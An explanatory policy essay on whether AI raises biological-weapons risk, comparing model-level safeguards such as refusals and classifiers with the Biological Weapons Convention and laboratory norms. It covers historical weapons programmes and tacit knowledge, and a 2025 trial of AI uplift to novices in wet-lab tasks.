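# AI-Enabled Biological Weapons: Model Safeguards Compared with Treaties and Laboratory Norms

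## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or other living agents, or the toxins that organisms produce, to harm people, animals or plants. Nearly every state has renounced them by treaty. In the past few years, governments, AI companies and researchers have begun to worry that artificial intelligence could enable more people to make such weapons, or help skilled people make worse ones. If AI can do this, where should governments and companies put their effort?

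Researchers in AI safety (the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems) and several AI companies want to put safeguards on the model itself. Many arms control scholars would rather strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, along with its scientific review and the norms of biology laboratories.

### Two answers

A model-level safeguard is a measure that a developer applies to an AI model or to people's access to it. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or add a classifier, a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Developers can also monitor accounts for misuse, filter hazardous material out of the training data, or withhold the model's weights, the numbers it is made of. In the United States such safeguards are mostly voluntary, according to a paper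 from Harvard's Belfer Center.

The case for model safeguards begins with the spread of knowledge. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, written for the AI-safety training organisation BlueDot Impact, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue that cheaper bioengineering and better models together lower the barrier to engineered weapons, both for rich states and for people with little skill or money. They point to models that outperform experts on tests of laboratory problem-solving, and they expect AI to help attack faster than defence because physical defences improve more slowly than software. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for mandatory outside testing of models, including for biological weapons risks, and for a government power to block any model whose risks are unacceptable, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to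 block new models*. Model safeguards appeal partly because they can be changed quickly. A company can change what its model will answer for all its users at once, while a change to the BWC needs agreement from governments that have trouble agreeing on a meeting report.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, gives the fullest statement of the arms-control side in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She writes that since the 1980s commentators have greeted each new biological technology as the one that would let untrained people make weapons. The record of past weapons programmes suggests that the main obstacle was tacit knowledge, and seldom access to technology. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice, or that a team holds in common, and that nobody can fully write down. An AI model's instructions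 are still written instructions, which a novice cannot check and which need adapting to the laboratory at hand even when they are correct. She therefore wants policy to make expertise harder to acquire and the stages of a programme harder to join up, through export controls and on-site inspections under the BWC.

Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Kathleen Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, accepts that AI could become a concern for weapons development but judges that the possibility "remains distant". In *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Filippa Lentzos treats AI as one of several advances that strain institutions designed for an earlier technological era. She says the task is to adapt those institutions, implement their rules and build trust. Cross and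 Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, object to technological determinism, the belief that a capability, once it exists, drives states to adopt it. They argue that states decide whether to build weapons for political, military and bureaucratic reasons, and that advances in biology have not so far led to more state programmes.

### What the treaty already bans

The BWC, which has 15 articles, opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists 189 member states on its page *Biological Weapons Convention*, and SIPRI counts 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. Under Article I each member undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only their use. Article III forbids members to help anyone else obtain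 them. Article IV obliges each member to prohibit and prevent these acts within its own territory, so national law has to make them crimes for private persons too.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic ...", along with weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile ends. Under this rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, the ban depends on purpose and is not limited to a list of agents or technologies. A laboratory may keep a small sample of a dangerous pathogen to test a vaccine, but it breaches the treaty if it holds more than peaceful work could explain. A list would have needed revision as biology advanced, and a new agent would have been lawful until someone added it.

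A biological weapon made with AI is therefore already illegal. The Convention covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and Lalitha Sundaram, who works on biological risk at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, concludes that it applies whether or not somebody used AI. Some analysts, however, see gaps in what the treaty covers. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, praises the general purpose criterion but finds that the treaty implicitly focuses on disease in humans, animals and plants. It proposes widening the definition to include harm to infrastructure and threats that combine biology with cyberattack. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, likewise wants measures under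 the treaty to cover agriculture and materiel as well as AI-enabled risks. Both proposals concern which harms the treaty should cover, and neither would change the general purpose criterion.

Enforcement is much weaker than the ban. No international body inspects BWC members for compliance. A state that suspects another can consult it under Article V, or can ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI, where any of the five permanent members can veto the request. The BWC has a small support unit, whereas the chemical weapons treaty has a standing technical secretariat. BWC members agreed in December 2022 to set up a Working Group, which has been negotiating since 2023 over how to strengthen the treaty.

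Inspection would be hard in any case, because much of biology is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge, materials and tools can serve peaceful or hostile ends. Lewis (2026) recalls in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries, since some of their equipment could serve a weapons programme. Nathan Paxton observes in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. Under the general purpose criterion, legality depends on purpose, which is the hardest thing for an inspector to determine from a fermenter or for an AI company's classifier to determine from a technical question.

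### Which AI, and in whose hands

"AI" here covers at least two kinds of tool. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn mainly from text and answer questions in ordinary language. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as genetic sequences or the shapes of proteins, and help scientists predict or design biological components. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), summarising a discussion among specialists, warned that language models may spread relevant knowledge and problem-solving to a wider range of users, while design tools may extend what sophisticated actors can do.

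Safeguards for chatbots therefore differ from those for design tools. A chatbot can decline a question asked in English, but a design tool typically takes in biological data and returns more of it, with no stated request to refuse. Its developer has to rely more on choosing what data to train it on or who can use it.

For either kind of tool, the dispute is about uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. A chatbot that repeats what a library or a search engine would have supplied gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Sundaram notes that assessments of language models have ranged from serious alarm to the finding that they helped about as much as an ordinary internet search. She also cites the US National Academies, which concluded in a 2025 study that AI is most useful at the design stage and that AI-enabled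 biological tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a digital design into something physical.

Lewis, who writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that in August 2026 US researchers used AI to design new viruses meant only to attack bacteria. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) treats this work as a reason to build several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates a weapon. Lewis concedes that AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design, but argues that they are as hard to use as before and that the reasons not to use them have not changed.

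With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests to it, so the developer can refuse or filter requests, monitor use and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. Universities, small companies and poorer countries benefit a good deal from this access, so proposals to restrict release meet resistance. Even Amodei, who regards capable open-weight models as a serious risk, says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

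The possible users differ as much as the models. A state can pay for laboratories and trained staff, and can run or train its own models if a foreign company refuses to serve it, but it usually lacks a reason to want biological weapons. Cross and Carus attribute the rarity of biological warfare mainly to the weapons' poor military value and secondarily to the stigma attached to them. However, they also note the US government's April 2025 assessment that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes.

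Small groups and lone actors face the opposite problem. They may have ample motive but lack a state's money, facilities and accumulated experience, and a lone actor has only one person's skill to draw on. Cross and Carus think that only apocalyptic groups would want to cause harm on the scale of a pandemic, and report that exhaustive searches have found no such group today. This is somewhat reassuring, but such searches are poorly suited to finding one person who has told nobody about their plans.

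### Where the two sides part

The camp that favours software safeguards and the camp that favours diplomacy overlap. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that technologies such as AI are not "benign". She objects to regulation as the first response, and would base any rules on observation of what working scientists can and cannot do with AI. Sundaram allows that interactive instruction and laboratory automation might erode the barrier of tacit knowledge. Andrew Weber, who oversaw chemical and biological defence at the Pentagon under President Obama, goes further. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), he called for limiting the most capable biological models to trusted researchers, citing state weapons programmes.

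Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI* that Amodei asked the Council in September 2026 to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. NTI has welcomed the use of AI to help uphold the BWC.

The remaining disagreement is partly a factual one about what stops most would-be attackers. If the main obstacle is a shortage of written knowledge, a chatbot that supplies it is dangerous and one that refuses prevents real harm. If the main obstacle is a lack of skill and organisation, refusals withhold information that attackers could already get, and also deny legitimate biologists some useful answers.

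The dispute is also about the burden of proof. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that starting from worst cases produces costly and ineffective programmes, including several of the biosecurity projects that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Guerra wants defences in place before the capability becomes undeniable. Either position could be wrong, but acting too late is harder to reverse, because a government can repeal an unnecessary rule but cannot withdraw model weights that thousands of people have already copied.

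The sceptics also disagree among themselves. Lewis calls biological weapons "easy to create, but hard to use", whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mainly argues that creating them is hard. Cross and Carus hold that norms play an important part in states' restraint, but that the weapons' lack of military use explains more of it. If they are right, strengthening the norm would achieve less than some advocates of the BWC hope, and a technology that made the weapons more controllable would be more worrying than one that made them easier to build.

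### Five barriers

Much of the dispute is easier to judge when the obstacles between a person and a usable weapon are divided into five categories. Each measure discussed below can then be assessed by which obstacles it raises and against whom.

- *Motive.* Somebody has to want a biological weapon, and to prefer it to the other means of violence available.
- *Written knowledge.* This is everything that a text, a database or a chatbot can convey.
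- *Materials.* A project needs biological agents, supplies and equipment, many of which have ordinary peaceful uses.
- *Hands-on and organisational skill.* This includes the tacit knowledge of individuals and teams, and the management that holds the stages of a project together.
- *Delivery.* The makers have to bring the weapon to its target with the effect they intended.

A would-be attacker has to overcome all five barriers, and both camps can cite this in support of their position. In an illustration with invented numbers, a group that already has the motive has an even chance of overcoming each of the barriers of knowledge, materials and delivery, and a 1 in 100 chance of acquiring the skill. If these chances are independent, they multiply to a 1 in 800 chance of success. If AI made the written knowledge certain, the chance would double to 1 in 400. An AI-safety researcher could correctly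 say that the risk had doubled, and an arms-control scholar could correctly say that the attempt would still almost always fail. If AI instead raised the chance of acquiring the skill from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the risk would grow tenfold. The real barriers are not independent, since written instructions are of little use to someone who cannot carry them out, but the arithmetic shows why so much of the dispute is about whether AI can teach people to do laboratory work in addition to describing it.

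## Why past biological weapons programmes struggled

Nobody has measured how likely people who want a biological weapon are to acquire the skill to make one, so the sceptics argue from history. Most draw on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who with a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the American and Soviet weapons programmes. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), an article with the same title as her 2014 book, she found that intangible obstacles held back small state programmes and terrorists much as they did large programmes, and especially hindered covert programmes.

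She argues that written instructions are always incomplete, and that the people and teams who have the missing skills cannot easily pass them on. Each stage of the work needs different expertise, and having to work in secret slows learning.

### What a protocol leaves out

A protocol, the written procedure for an experiment, contains only what its writers could put into words. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of biologists who remark that their cells look happy. They have learned to see this by experience and cannot explain it to a beginner. Published papers leave out even more. In Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), where several scholars discuss her book, Philip Egert notes that one controversial influenza study took ten years to prepare and four to carry out,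 and was published as an eight-page article.

A protocol also depends on the equipment, supplies and staff of the laboratory where it was written. These differ elsewhere, so each new site has to adapt the procedure, and people seldom write down the changes they make.

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to who holds it. Personal knowledge belongs to one individual, who builds it up over years of practice and may be unaware of some of it. It passes to another person through long work side by side, sometimes without either noticing. Communal knowledge belongs to a team that has worked on a project together. No member has all of it, and most of it disappears when the team breaks up. Organisational knowledge consists of an institution's habits, such as how it divides up work and how its people reason about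 a result. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that repeating or adapting past work takes all three kinds, and that no single person can have them all.

The same loss occurs outside biology. Alex Spelling, a historian who also took part in Eden and colleagues' roundtable, recalls that the United States had trouble remaking a foam material for its Trident warheads in the early 2000s, after many of the specialists had retired.

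A laboratory that has mastered a dangerous organism must still produce the agent in quantity, keep it stable, test it and find a way to deliver it before it has a weapon. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) points out that each of these stages needs its own teams and organisation, and that the teams have to cooperate. When the Soviet Union set up a weapons institute called Vector in the 1970s, even the leading virologists it recruited needed about five years to learn the weapons side of the work, despite having teachers from an older weapons laboratory. American veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades. She also cites research from the 1990s that found a similar delay in nuclear weapons work, where a civilian physicist takes five to ten years to become a weapons physicist.

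In the same interview she describes asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could do what he had done. He said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage, and at each one he thought of something else they would need to know, until he concluded that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way. This suggests that experts overlook much of their own skill, although her questions also invited them to think of difficulties.

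### Stepnogorsk

The Soviet Union designed an anthrax weapon at an institute in Russia and assigned its production to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant received extensive protocols and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant's infrastructure, people and surroundings then took three more years of experiment and testing. The plant took five years to achieve production, and the finished weapon differed from the Russian original. The plant assigned to produce a Soviet smallpox weapon also needed that weapon's designers on site.

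Stepnogorsk is the sceptics' best case because it rules out many other explanations for a programme's difficulties. The plant had Soviet funding, the documents, the samples and a trained workforce, but it lacked the designers' personal know-how.

The case is limited evidence about what a terrorist with a chatbot could do, for two reasons. The plant had to produce a military weapon on an industrial scale, while a small group might settle for far less. It is also unclear how much of their help the visitors could have written down if someone had known which questions to ask. An AI tutor might replace that part of the help, because its user can keep asking questions, but the rest would still require a visit.

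### Secrecy and Aum Shinrikyo

The Soviet programme expanded after the country signed the BWC, so it had to be kept secret. People solve technical problems by talking to colleagues and admitting what went wrong, and secrecy discourages both. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, the programme scattered its projects among distant sites, and the KGB, the Communist Party and the official trade unions interfered in the science. Some staff falsified results. The Soviet programme had begun twenty years before the American one, yet by the 1960s the two had achieved about the same. In its last two decades, when it was best funded, it failed to produce weapons based on genetically engineered agents.

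Smaller programmes did worse. Iraq's regime replaced professional scientists with party loyalists. In South Africa, the scientists were completely free from political control, and the programme's director used that freedom to enrich himself.

If secrecy does this much damage, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has been more useful than its lack of inspectors suggests. It pushed programmes into secrecy, which made skill harder to build up. Many analysts regret this because secret programmes are harder to find. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that drawback but thinks the damage to the programmes matters more. She wants inspections partly because even the threat of one interrupts work.

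Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent in 1995, is the main example of a biological weapons programme outside government. It had money, a well-equipped laboratory and years of relative calm, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says it operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do. It tried repeatedly to use biological weapons between 1990 and 1995, but *Synthetic biology and biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) reports that it never made anyone ill with them. The cult picked people for devotion over competence, and it lost some of the skill it had acquired when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid attention.

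Bad management cannot fully explain the cult's failure with biological weapons, because the same organisation, with the same leader and the same paranoia, killed people with a chemical weapon. One study of the cult, which Marris and colleagues quote, suggests that biological weapons require more hands-on knowledge, whereas chemists can get further with documents. Marris and colleagues object to this contrast because they think all science depends on tacit knowledge, but biological weapons could still depend on it more, which would fit the cult's record.

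### What counts as failure

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who admired the book, objected in Eden and colleagues' roundtable that it never clearly defines success. He pointed to the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk. If the wind had blown towards the city, he wrote, the leak might have killed tens of thousands, at a time when, by the book's account, the Soviet Union was still years from a proper weapon. An army wants a weapon it can aim without harming its own troops. Someone who only wants to kill many people has fewer requirements, so Hymans worried that the history of military programmes overstates the difficulty.

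Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a footnote in the book defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, while Iraq, South Africa and Aum did not. Sverdlovsk was an accident with an agent still in development. This reply answers the complaint about definitions but doesn't resolve Hymans's worry, because an unfinished product could have done as much damage as a finished one. The definition also excludes small attacks. Hymans noted that South Africa's programme fulfilled its main assignment, which was to supply poisons for assassination.

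Another participant, Alexander Montgomery, wondered how a programme as badly run as the Soviet one had produced anything useful. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits a few facility directors and politicians who found ways round the system. She calls biological weapons "not unfeasible" but very difficult to develop.

Her book examines only five programmes, three of which failed by her definition. If each of those three had started with an independent 40 per cent chance of success, all three would still have failed more than one time in five, so this few cases cannot show that the odds of success are low. The sceptical argument rests on the detailed evidence of why things went wrong. That evidence is much better than the count of failures, though it comes largely from two very large state programmes.

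Tacit knowledge is also no obstacle to people who already have it. Marris and colleagues recall that US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, to Bruce Ivins, a biologist who worked for the Department of Defense. They criticise policy for concentrating on keeping outsiders away from biology and largely ignoring the professionals who work in it.

### The de-skilling debate

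"De-skilling" means that tools and standard methods take over work that used to require training. In biology, the word spread with synthetic biology, a field that emerged at the start of this century and aimed to make organisms easier to engineer. Its promoters said anyone would soon be able to engineer them, and security analysts replied that "anyone" would include terrorists. Two political scientists then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted by Jefferson and colleagues, called the field "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge".

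Jefferson and colleagues found five "myths" in these discussions:

- Synthetic biology is de-skilling biology and making its advances easier for terrorists to exploit.
- It has created a movement of amateur biologists who could supply terrorists with knowledge and equipment.
- Cheaper DNA, made to order by outside companies, will make it easier for terrorists to create dangerous agents.
- Synthetic biology could produce radically new pathogens.
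- Terrorists want biological weapons in order to kill on a mass scale.

They used "myth" to mean an assumption that people in policy circles repeat without examining it, and that shapes what governments fund, rather than a falsehood. They challenged the first myth by reporting that professional laboratories still struggled with every stage of the supposedly simple process. Standard parts help manufacturers build aeroplanes, they added, but do not enable a member of the public to build one. They found that the amateurs doing advanced work were mostly trained biologists, and that buying DNA was an early step in a long job. On the fifth myth, they noted that past attacks had been small, and that most disarmament experts considered a small attack a real danger but a sophisticated large one very unlikely.

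Their answer to the fourth has held up less well. They noted that the researchers in the two most often cited experiments had not designed the dangerous result. Researchers have since designed new viruses with AI, although these infect only bacteria.

The paper acknowledges that everyone involved has interests, including its own authors. Founders of a new field gain by promising a revolution, and security experts gain by warning of one. Scholars who study how science works, as the authors do, have a reason to stress how complicated it is, because that creates a need for their expertise. AI companies now face the same difficulty as the founders of synthetic biology. A company that advertises a model as a great help to laboratory scientists cannot easily claim that it would be no help to anyone else.

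*Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (Revill and Jefferson, 2014) complicates the sceptical case. It concluded that information technology had already helped to partly erode some aspects of tacit knowledge. The paper uses categories from the sociologist Harry Collins: "weak" tacit knowledge, which people could write down but have not; "somatic" knowledge, which is bodily skill; and "collective" knowledge, which arises when different experts work together. Weak tacit knowledge is the most exposed to the internet, because somebody online may eventually answer a question that a protocol left open. Revill and Jefferson still held that neglecting tacit knowledge distorts judgements of the threat. But if websites had lowered the barrier by 2014, the Soviet experience is a poor guide to how high it is now.

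### Is inexperience a safeguard?

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, made a stronger challenge in October 2026. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. People can learn routine laboratory work fairly quickly. Expert judgement, such as working out why something new has gone wrong, can take years to develop and usually requires a mentor, and the scientists accept that it is a real barrier to novices. They ask which of these skills a dangerous outcome would require, and conclude that governments should not rely on attackers' inexperience. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

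They also cite iGEM, a yearly competition in which about 7,500 students engineer living systems. Jefferson and colleagues had used the same competition to argue the opposite. Researchers who followed iGEM teams saw many failed experiments and considerable help from senior staff. One student gave up laboratory work after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics. Both readings can be right, because students do learn, but under supervision that an attacker would lack. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, likewise traces laboratory skill to hands-on mentorship and says that assessments of AI risk leave it out.

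The two sides are partly arguing about different tasks. Jia and colleagues consider whether a novice could carry out laboratory work on a pathogen, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the whole route to a weapon that causes mass casualties. The scientists at Vector had every basic skill and still needed five years, which suggests that ordinary training is not enough for a state-style weapon, though it is weaker evidence about a cruder attack.

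Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI could take the mentor's place, partly because a novice cannot check a model's advice. This objection has weakened as models have improved, since users have fewer errors to catch. She also argues that even perfect advice does not teach manual skills. That is still true, but people learn these skills through practice, and a model's guidance may reduce how much practice they need. A 2025 laboratory trial tested with novices whether AI could fill the mentor's role.

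Kathleen Vogel, writing for Centrum Balticum, mentions the concern that automated "cloud" laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, might one day produce weapons on demand. Jefferson and colleagues had already asked analysts to separate the tasks a robot could do reliably from those that still need manual skill, which remains the right way to study the problem. A cloud laboratory's customer would need less manual skill but would still have to judge the results, and the company that owned the robots could ask what the work was for.

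Secrecy hurt past programmes because they needed many people and could not let them talk freely. AI might change this organisational barrier. If an AI system could do some of those people's work, a plot would need fewer members, and its organisers would have less to hide from them. None of the five programmes had this option, so their history is weaker evidence about someone working alone with AI than about a government starting a conventional programme today.

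### Why few states have wanted these weapons

Difficulty is only one possible reason why biological weapons are rare. In the NTI essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues cite a study of the 44 countries suspected of seeking such weapons since 1915. It found that 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Cross and Carus put the number of programmes at about two dozen, with no more than ten active at once. Most employed fewer than 100 people and never had an effective weapon.

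These figures both support and weaken the argument that programmes failed because biological weapons are difficult to make. A government that assigns fewer than 100 people to a project is not treating it as a high priority, so some programmes may have failed mainly for lack of effort. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people and got considerably further.

The record of use fits Cross and Carus's view that biological weapons have little military value. Only Japan has used them on a large scale, in its war against China. Britain, France and the United States gave them up and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. Several programmes began because an influential scientist pressed for one with only a vague idea of its military purpose, which the armed forces then tried to work out. Security services ran others because they wanted a quiet means of assassination.

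For similar reasons, Cross and Carus doubt that progress in biology will start an arms race. Rivals in an arms race watch each other's arsenals and try to match them. States keep biological programmes secret and seldom hold stockpiles, so there is little to match, and a government cannot deter an enemy with a weapon it must deny having. Russia has spent a decade accusing the United States and others of running biological weapons programmes, but they know of no country that has responded by starting its own.

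Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane are less confident in their essay for Bertherat and colleagues' collection. They argue that suspicion between states can drive an arms race, and that a government might want a deniable way to damage a rival's economy or a cheaper deterrent than nuclear weapons. They fear that Covid-19 made biological weapons more attractive by showing how much harm a disease can do. Cross and Carus draw the opposite lesson, that a pandemic nobody could control would put governments off such weapons. No one has evidence from inside a government that would settle this, and Nathan Paxton writes in the same collection that the field lacks a grounded understanding of why states do or don't seek these weapons.

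The number of suspected state programmes, which Cross and Carus call historically low, may be low partly because programmes are hard to detect. They say that intelligence agencies can hardly detect a small covert programme, and that American agencies grossly underestimated the Soviet effort. This weakens the case against an arms race.

Claims that biological weapons are easy to make may themselves give terrorists a reason to pursue them. According to Eden and colleagues' roundtable, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, said his group had considered biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, speculated that such American statements were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Montgomery half-seriously suggested letting them waste it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected that this was too risky because intelligence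 agencies judge these programmes poorly, and what proves impossible in one setting may be possible in another. She would rather have officials explain publicly how hard the weapons are to make. Public warnings that AI lets anyone make them could instead attract groups that would otherwise have chosen explosives.

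## What experiments show about AI's help to novices

The people Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed had learned weapons work from colleagues, in programmes that closed decades ago. Researchers test whether a chatbot can do some of that teaching by giving one group of beginners an AI model and the internet, and a similar group the internet alone. They then measure the difference in the groups' performance, which is called uplift.

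RAND, an American research organisation, published one of the first such comparisons in 2024. Small teams planned an imaginary biological attack, some with a chatbot and some without, and specialists judged how workable the plans were. Their ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The models were early ones that sometimes refused to help, and the teams did not have to carry out any part of their plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise describes controlled studies that found little evidence that general-purpose models add much to what is already on the internet.

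By early 2025, however, models were beating specialists on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. On one test of virology troubleshooting, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists, even though the experts were answering questions in their own specialties. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, explains that companies could use such scores to help rule out danger only while models scored below experts. But higher scores could not establish danger, because answering a question about an experiment is different from performing one.

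### The Active Site trial

Righetti and the research non-profit Active Site therefore put novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had ten or fewer participants, or were brief.

The team recruited 153 people around Boston, none of whom had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. After everyone had taken a four-hour lesson in using chatbots, the team gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Because the groups were chosen at random, any large difference in their results would probably be due to the AI.

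Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory and received safety training but no scientific instruction. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how. Those in the AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore measured what the models could contribute without the classifiers, and did not test whether the classifiers work.

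The study had five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and using cells to produce a harmless virus that cannot reproduce unaided. A warm-up task tested whether people could handle small volumes of liquid accurately, and a final task tested whether they could measure genetic material. Together, the tasks imitated the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, which the team had registered publicly in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks.

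The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from, which matters because several parties involved had an interest in the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues write that funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. Kathleen Vogel, who considers AI-assisted weapons a distant possibility, also sat on the board.

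### What happened

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four. The trial gave no sign that AI helped people complete the whole sequence.

On the separate tasks, the AI group usually did somewhat better. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of each group that succeeded:

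| Task | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The difference in growing cells came closest, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success rates for growing cells was significant, with 51 of 64 succeeding in the AI group and 40 of 64 in the other group. One significant result among several tests is weak evidence on its own.

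The AI group's advantage appears more consistently in partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and found that the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. These comparisons are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the result is weaker evidence than 21 separate findings would be. In a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task. AI seems to have helped most at the start, when a beginner does not yet know what to look up.

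The result surprised most of those who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for forecasts before the results were known. The median forecast among all 77 was that 12 per cent of participants would complete the core sequence with the internet alone and 27 per cent with AI. The virologists were the least accurate group, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent. That ranking is uncertain because there were so few of them, but they may have failed to allow for their own skill, as the former weapons scientists did.

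### What the numbers can rule out

The main comparison is fragile because so few people completed the sequence. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8 per cent, above that of the group without AI. The team planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it, and the trial would very likely have detected a difference that large. At the success rates the team actually found, it would have missed a true doubling of the odds of success nearly two times in three.

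Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this sort about 1.4 times as likely. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. If 20 per cent of novices succeed at a task without AI, the best estimate is that 28 per cent would succeed with it, but any figure from about 15 to 52 per cent would be consistent with that range.

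That range includes modest harm, no effect, and a benefit that more than doubles the success rate, so the trial doesn't establish whether AI helped novices. It does make a fivefold or tenfold benefit very unlikely for these tasks and these models. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less reliable than one planned in advance. The 1.4 estimate applies to a single typical task. For the whole core sequence, the same statistical model gave 1.3, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

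These results do not translate directly into the chance of a biological attack. The organisers supplied the building, equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants attempt the tasks as separate exercises. Of the five barriers, the trial removed materials and did not test motive or delivery. It also left out the organisational part of the skill barrier, since everyone worked alone. These omissions made the participants' situation easier than an attacker's, but it was harder in other ways, because they could not study at home or ask a person for help and had to stop after 156 hours.

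Many people in the AI group also made limited use of it. Forty per cent never showed a model a photograph of their work, although a picture might have helped it diagnose a problem. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests beginners learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

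### Wrong advice or unpractised hands?

When the trial came out, some readers took it as confirmation that biology depends on tacit knowledge. If inexperience was the problem, better models might change little. Others replied that the models of mid-2025 did not give good enough advice, in which case the barrier could fall with the next release.

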